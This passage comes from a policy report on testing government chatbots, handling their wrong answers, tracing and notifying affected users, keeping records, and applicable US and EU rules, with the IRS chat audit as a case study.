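If a caseworker needs 20 minutes to write the answer key for each question and five minutes to mark the chatbot's answer, 300 questions take 125 hours, or a little over three working weeks. Complicated legal tasks take much longer: Nagl reports about three expert hours per item for a set of Chinese legal practice tasks. At that rate, 300 items would take 900 hours, or roughly half a working year. Most questions about fees and forms should be far quicker, but a town with one part-time lawyer would still struggle to test that many.

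Agencies can reduce the testing each must do by sharing a chatbot. The Government of Canada tells its teams that AI Answers, its central assistant, should meet their users' needs in most cases, so they don't have to build their own. Courts in the same state could also share a chatbot and an answer key, because they apply much of the same law. Each court would then need to check only local matters, such as its own filing rules and opening hours.

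A town that buys a chatbot can ask the supplier for test results, but the town or a neighbouring one should write the test questions, keep them hidden from the supplier, and mark the answers. The contract should let the town see which passages the system retrieved for each answer. Otherwise, the town could tell that an answer was wrong but not whether the search or the model caused the error.

The court can also reduce what it has to test. If most callers ask the same 60 questions, a lawyer can write 60 answers, and the software only has to match each question to the right one. The court would still need to check that the software does this correctly when people word their questions differently, but it wouldn't have to check every reply for new errors.

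A court with time to test 91 new, hidden questions could use them all on forms and fees. If the chatbot made no errors, the upper bound on its error rate would be 3.2%, which may be acceptable for those subjects. For questions about appeal deadlines, the court could show text prewritten by a lawyer and a phone number until it has time to test more.

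## What should an agency do after a wrong answer has gone out?

An agency that discovers a wrong answer should stop its chatbot from repeating it, fix the cause, find the other people who received it and tell them what to do now. If the answer made them miss a deadline or incur a penalty, the agency should use any discretion it has to remedy the harm. Several agencies are known to have repaired a faulty chatbot, but there is much less evidence of agencies contacting the people it had misled.

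### One wrong answer, from discovery to remedy

Suppose the carer asked her question on 9 March, and the chatbot told her about the £150 limit but not the duty to report a new job. She started work a week later. On 18 May the agency demanded repayment of her grant, and she replied with a screenshot of the answer.

Before changing anything, staff should save her conversation, the passages the system retrieved, and the versions of the pages and the model it used. Otherwise they may be unable to reproduce the error. They should also suspend the automatic deletion of other conversations about the grant.

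The agency should then stop the chatbot from giving the wrong answer the same day. It can usually do this without closing the whole service, by having the chatbot answer every question about work and the carer's grant with a phone number and a text approved by a lawyer. Closing the service makes more sense when the errors cover many subjects or nobody knows how far they extend. Malaysia disabled the MyGOV chatbot on the day a reporter found its mistakes. New York kept MyCity online for about 22 months after reporters published its mistakes.

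The correction depends on the cause. In the carer's case, the guidance was right but the search found only one of the two passages she needed. Staff could improve the search, or they could add the reporting duty to "Working while you claim", which would also help people who read the page themselves. The Dutch town of Wijchen corrects its chatbot by editing its website. An employee checks afterwards whether the answers were correct, according to the town's entry in the national register of algorithms, *Chatbot municipal website*. Editing the website may not help if the model misread a page that was already clear.

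Before letting the chatbot answer questions on the subject again, staff should ask it the carer's question in several wordings and rerun the high-harm test questions, because a change that improves one answer can make another worse.

Next, staff need to find everyone else who got the same answer. Searching the logs for "£150" would miss answers that expressed the limit differently. If the logs record which passages the system retrieved, staff can look for conversations where it retrieved "Working while you claim" but not "Report a change". Suppose this finds 700 of the 6,000 conversations about the grant, and 520 of those 700 contain the omission. Staff then read 300 of the other 5,300, chosen at random, and find no more cases. They can then be 95% confident that the omission appears in at most about 1% of the 5,300, or about 50 conversations.

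The agency could put a notice like this in each user's chat history, directly below the original answer:

> On 9 March you asked about working while you claim the carer's grant. Our answer left out the rule that you must report a new job within 14 days of starting it. If you have started a job, you have until 30 June to report it. We will treat your report as on time, and you will not have to repay any grant because it was late.

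An email or phone alert about the error should give few details, since other people may see the screen. The agency should also publish the correction, with the dates when the chatbot started and stopped giving the wrong answer. Someone who cleared their chat history, or whose conversation the agency has deleted, could then use the notice as evidence.

For minor mistakes, such as a wrong phone number, a correction on the website is probably enough. If an agency wrote to people about every small error, they might ignore a notice about a serious one.

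The body that enforces the rule has to make the promise in the last sentence of the notice. If a central government team runs the chatbot, it needs the agreement of the department that pays the grant. The relief should also match the error. The carer earned £140 a week, so she would have kept her grant if she had reported the job. Waiving the repayment gives her only what she was entitled to. A carer who earned £170 got the correct limit from the chatbot, so the omission would excuse her late report but not entitle her to the grant. The law usually makes it easier for an agency to waive a penalty than to pay a benefit that a statute rules out.

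The agency shouldn't make each person prove that they relied on the answer. If the logs show that someone received it and they reported a job late soon afterwards, the agency should normally accept that they relied on it.

### Finding errors before users do

The carer's agency learned of the omission only when it had already cost her money. Regular checks of live answers might have caught it sooner, but a small random sample can easily miss a fault that affects one subject. Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a week, 50 of which have the carer's omission, and staff check 100 at random. The chance that they see at least one faulty answer that week is:

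1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 0.39, or 39%

Staff would take about two and a half weeks on average to come across the wrong answer, by which time around 125 people would have received it. They would also have to notice what was missing, which is hard without an answer key.

Agencies would do better to sample each high-harm subject separately. If half of the answers about working while claiming the grant had the omission, checking ten of them would almost certainly reveal it. Few agencies could check every subject weekly, but they could rotate the subjects and prioritize those whose rules had just changed. Complaints, appeals and late reports can also point to wrong answers. If ten people give the same wrong reason for missing a deadline, the agency should ask where they got it.

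The Government Digital Service has a system that lets its AI team check the quality of GOV.UK Chat's answers and flag malicious use. UNC School of Law reports that US agencies have evaluated their automated tools mainly by user satisfaction and by how often the tools replied "I don't know". The second measure could push a team towards confident answers, because it counts every "I don't know" against the tool, even when that is the right reply.

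### The audit of the US tax collection chatbot

A June 2026 audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications*, found that the IRS had not assessed the accuracy or effectiveness of the chat tools in its collection service. This service deals with people who owe tax or have not filed a return. Since December 2021, it has had a scripted chatbot that can pass users to an employee in a live chat.

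In March 2025 the auditors followed 206 paths through the chatbot's menus and found 29 responses that needed improvement. Some had broken links, and one offered a form to download without explaining how to fill it in. They also tried 53 keywords or questions in the search box, and for 44 of them the chatbot either didn't recognise the term or gave an insufficient response. It didn't recognise "Debit Card", for example, and in some cases it displayed computer code. The Spanish version had no search box.

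The audit does not count answers that misstated the law, so these results don't show how often that happened. A broken link leaves a taxpayer without help, but it is less dangerous than a wrong deadline.

The chatbot ended some sessions with two survey questions and then thanked users with the words "We are collecting the information to help improve our service." When the auditors asked for the results, IRS officials said they neither collected nor reviewed the responses, so a taxpayer's report of an unhelpful answer would have gone unread.

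The statistics on live chats were unreliable too. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed only three. TIGTA counted 54% of live chats in 2023 and 2024 as unresolved, including those that people abandoned before reaching an employee, but it could not determine the precise number because the data was faulty. The IRS could not explain why so many chats had failed, but it made live chat permanent in June 2025.

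TIGTA made nine recommendations, and the IRS agreed with all of them:

| Recommendation | The IRS's reply |
|---|---|
| Check that the chat data are accurate and complete | Will identify options |
| Set standards and measures for effectiveness | Will look for possible measures |
| Correct the error in how the system calculates the length of a chat | Will work with the vendor |
| Make staff record exactly one outcome for each chat | Introduced new codes in January 2026; will consider further controls |
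| Introduce a live chat survey and assess the results | Will evaluate the options |
| Let chatbot users give written feedback | Has asked the vendor for the change |
| Formally review the performance of live chat staff | Done |
| Write procedures for managing live chat | Done |
| Fix the chatbot's links, responses and keywords, and add a Spanish search box | Has fixed the links and responses; has asked the vendor for the search box |

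The IRS counts the last four as already implemented, although two of them still depend at least partly on its vendor.

The first of TIGTA's nine recommendations concerns chat statistics, not the content of the answers. None of the nine specifically requires regular tests of whether the answers are legally correct, though the new standards for effectiveness could include them. TIGTA also did not recommend contacting taxpayers who had received a deficient response. Neither its audit nor Wijchen's register entry mentions a search for affected users, a notice to them or relief from penalties. Other agencies may have taken these steps without publicising them.

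### Retesting when the law or the model changes

A change in the law can make a chatbot's correct answer wrong. Osofsky told UNC School of Law that two or three people in an agency typically build and maintain a tool that millions will use, and that they don't always hear about legal changes. The lawyers who write the agency's guidance often know little about the automated tools.

One remedy is to include the chatbot in the process for changing a rule. Whoever drafts the new guidance would also write a few test questions, with the correct answers before and after the change. The chatbot team would run these questions before the change and again on the day it takes effect. For example, if the carer's limit rises to £160 on 6 April, someone who asks in March about a job starting in May needs to hear about both limits.

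GOV.UK Chat's search index updates automatically, but that doesn't help if a department publishes its new guidance late. A chatbot that stores answers for reuse, as America.gov does for up to two hours, also needs to clear the old answers.

A new model needs a full retest, and its average score can rise even if it makes new mistakes. Suppose the old model answered 270 of 300 test questions correctly. The new one corrects 15 of the old mistakes but misses nine questions that the old model got right. It now answers 276 correctly, so the score rises from 90% to 92%. Staff should still read those nine answers before switching, in case one concerns an appeal deadline.

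The agency should record the exact model version behind each answer. In its technical record of the pilot, the Government Digital Service gives the full identifier of the Claude Sonnet 4 version it used, not just the product name. If a fault appears after the agency switches models, dated version records make it much easier to work out which users got answers from the new one.

### Proving what the chatbot said

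The carer had a screenshot, but many people wouldn't think to take one. ACUS recommends that agencies let users get a written record of the conversation showing the date and time. A useful record would also include the whole question and answer, the pages cited and a reference number that matches the agency's log.

The Alaska Court System's guide to its probate chatbot, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions*, says that people can save an answer by taking a screenshot or pasting it into a Word document. Pasted text is weak evidence because anyone can edit it. The court keeps its own transcripts but tells users not to enter their names, so even if it found every copy of a wrong answer, it might not know whom to contact.

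Privacy is a good reason not to collect names or keep transcripts indefinitely. People may tell an official chatbot about an illness, a debt or an immigration problem, and a store of such conversations could harm them if it leaked or if another agency used it against them.

The Government Digital Service explained how it handles this conflict in a privacy notice for people testing GOV.UK Chat in October 2025. It uses a code linked to each person's sign-in to group their conversations. Users can clear the history from their device at any time, but the conversations remain on the servers for 12 months. Users can also request a copy of their personal data. The Government Digital Service shares data when the law requires it, for example under a court order.

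Under this policy, the Government Digital Service could probably trace most people who had received a wrong answer in the past year. The notice says the service uses the data to run, secure and improve the chatbot, but does not mention contacting people about mistakes. An agency that wants to send corrections should include that purpose in its privacy notice from the start, so that nobody has to debate in an emergency whether it is allowed.

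Twelve months can also be too short a time to keep conversations. Suppose someone asks in May 2026 whether income from a new sideline is taxable and gets the wrong answer. The online tax return for that year is not due until 31 January 2028, but the conversation would be deleted in May 2027. By the time the tax authority questioned the return, the only evidence of the answer might be a copy the taxpayer had saved.

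Croydon Council, in London, deletes its AI assistant's transcripts after 28 days and anonymises the conversations so that it cannot tell who said what. This protects residents' privacy better than keeping linked conversations for a year, but it means the council cannot notify individual residents who received a wrong answer. The carer's conversation would also have been deleted a month before the demand for repayment arrived.

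A digital signature could reduce the conflict between deleting conversations and keeping proof of what the chatbot said. The agency would give each user a copy of the conversation with a code that only its software could have produced. If the user presented that copy three years later, staff could confirm that nobody had altered it, even if the agency had deleted its own. The agency would still need its logs to find people who didn't know they had received a wrong answer.

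Records law may prevent an agency from deleting logs whenever it likes. US federal agencies may destroy federal records only under an approved schedule. The National Archives issued new advice on AI in August 2026 (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that an AI output is likely to be a federal record if an agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official business. The guidance's examples of common uses involve employees asking a model to do things like draft a document or summarise a meeting, so it is less clear how the test applies when a member of the public asks about a benefit. But under the guidance, agencies' records policies should also protect the legal and financial rights of people affected by the government,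 which is a strong argument for keeping an answer at least until the deadline it concerns has passed.

### What existing rules require

The ACUS recommendation comes closest to the steps above. ACUS asks agencies to correct errors promptly, let users report them, and display the date of the last update. It also calls for a public, searchable archive that identifies and explains each update, which would let the carer see when the chatbot's answer had changed. If an agency reserves the right to depart from its tool's answers, it should state that in the user's written record.

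ACUS only advises agencies, and its June 2022 recommendation does not ask them to trace or notify people who received a wrong answer. The recommendation was also written before generative chatbots were common. An agency can explain a change to a scripted answer by publishing the old and new versions, but a generative chatbot has no fixed text to compare. According to UNC School of Law, some agencies have since improved their disclaimers and record-keeping.

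The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets binding US policy. Its April 2025 memorandum requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI after launch. Monitoring should include periodic human review, where feasible, and be able to detect changes in the system or in how people use it. Agencies must also plan to reassess the AI after significant modifications and, where appropriate, give the public a way to offer feedback.

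It is unclear whether these duties, like the testing requirement, cover an official chatbot. The memorandum exempts small, short pilots that meet certain conditions, and it excludes software that follows only human-written rules, so it may not cover many scripted chatbots. The high-impact category still seems to matter in practice. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes advice from August 2026 that some uses of AI in hiring probably don't need the extra risk management.

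Even when the memorandum applies, it offers little to someone who acted on a wrong answer. It requires access to human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, for people affected by "AI-enabled decisions". The carer could appeal against the demand for repayment, but a person may have made that decision without any AI. Similarly, the British government's technical record for GOV.UK Chat lists no appeals process because the tool makes no decisions.

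OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) covers language models that agencies buy. It requires agencies to give "agency users" a way to report outputs that breach its unbiased AI principles. This requirement does not refer to the public.

In the European Union, the AI Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, whatever the system's risk category, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a public authority also counts as a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name.

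Providers of generative systems must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. An amending law gives systems in use before August until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me*. The law also postpones the Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems. Houthoff's *AI Act* gives 2 August 2030 as the date for those in the public sector, though a chatbot that only explains general rules may never count as high-risk.

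The duties now in force require that users be told they are talking to a chatbot, but they do not require its answers to be correct. A chatbot could give the carer the wrong appeal deadline and still comply, and these duties would not require the agency to tell her when it found the mistake.
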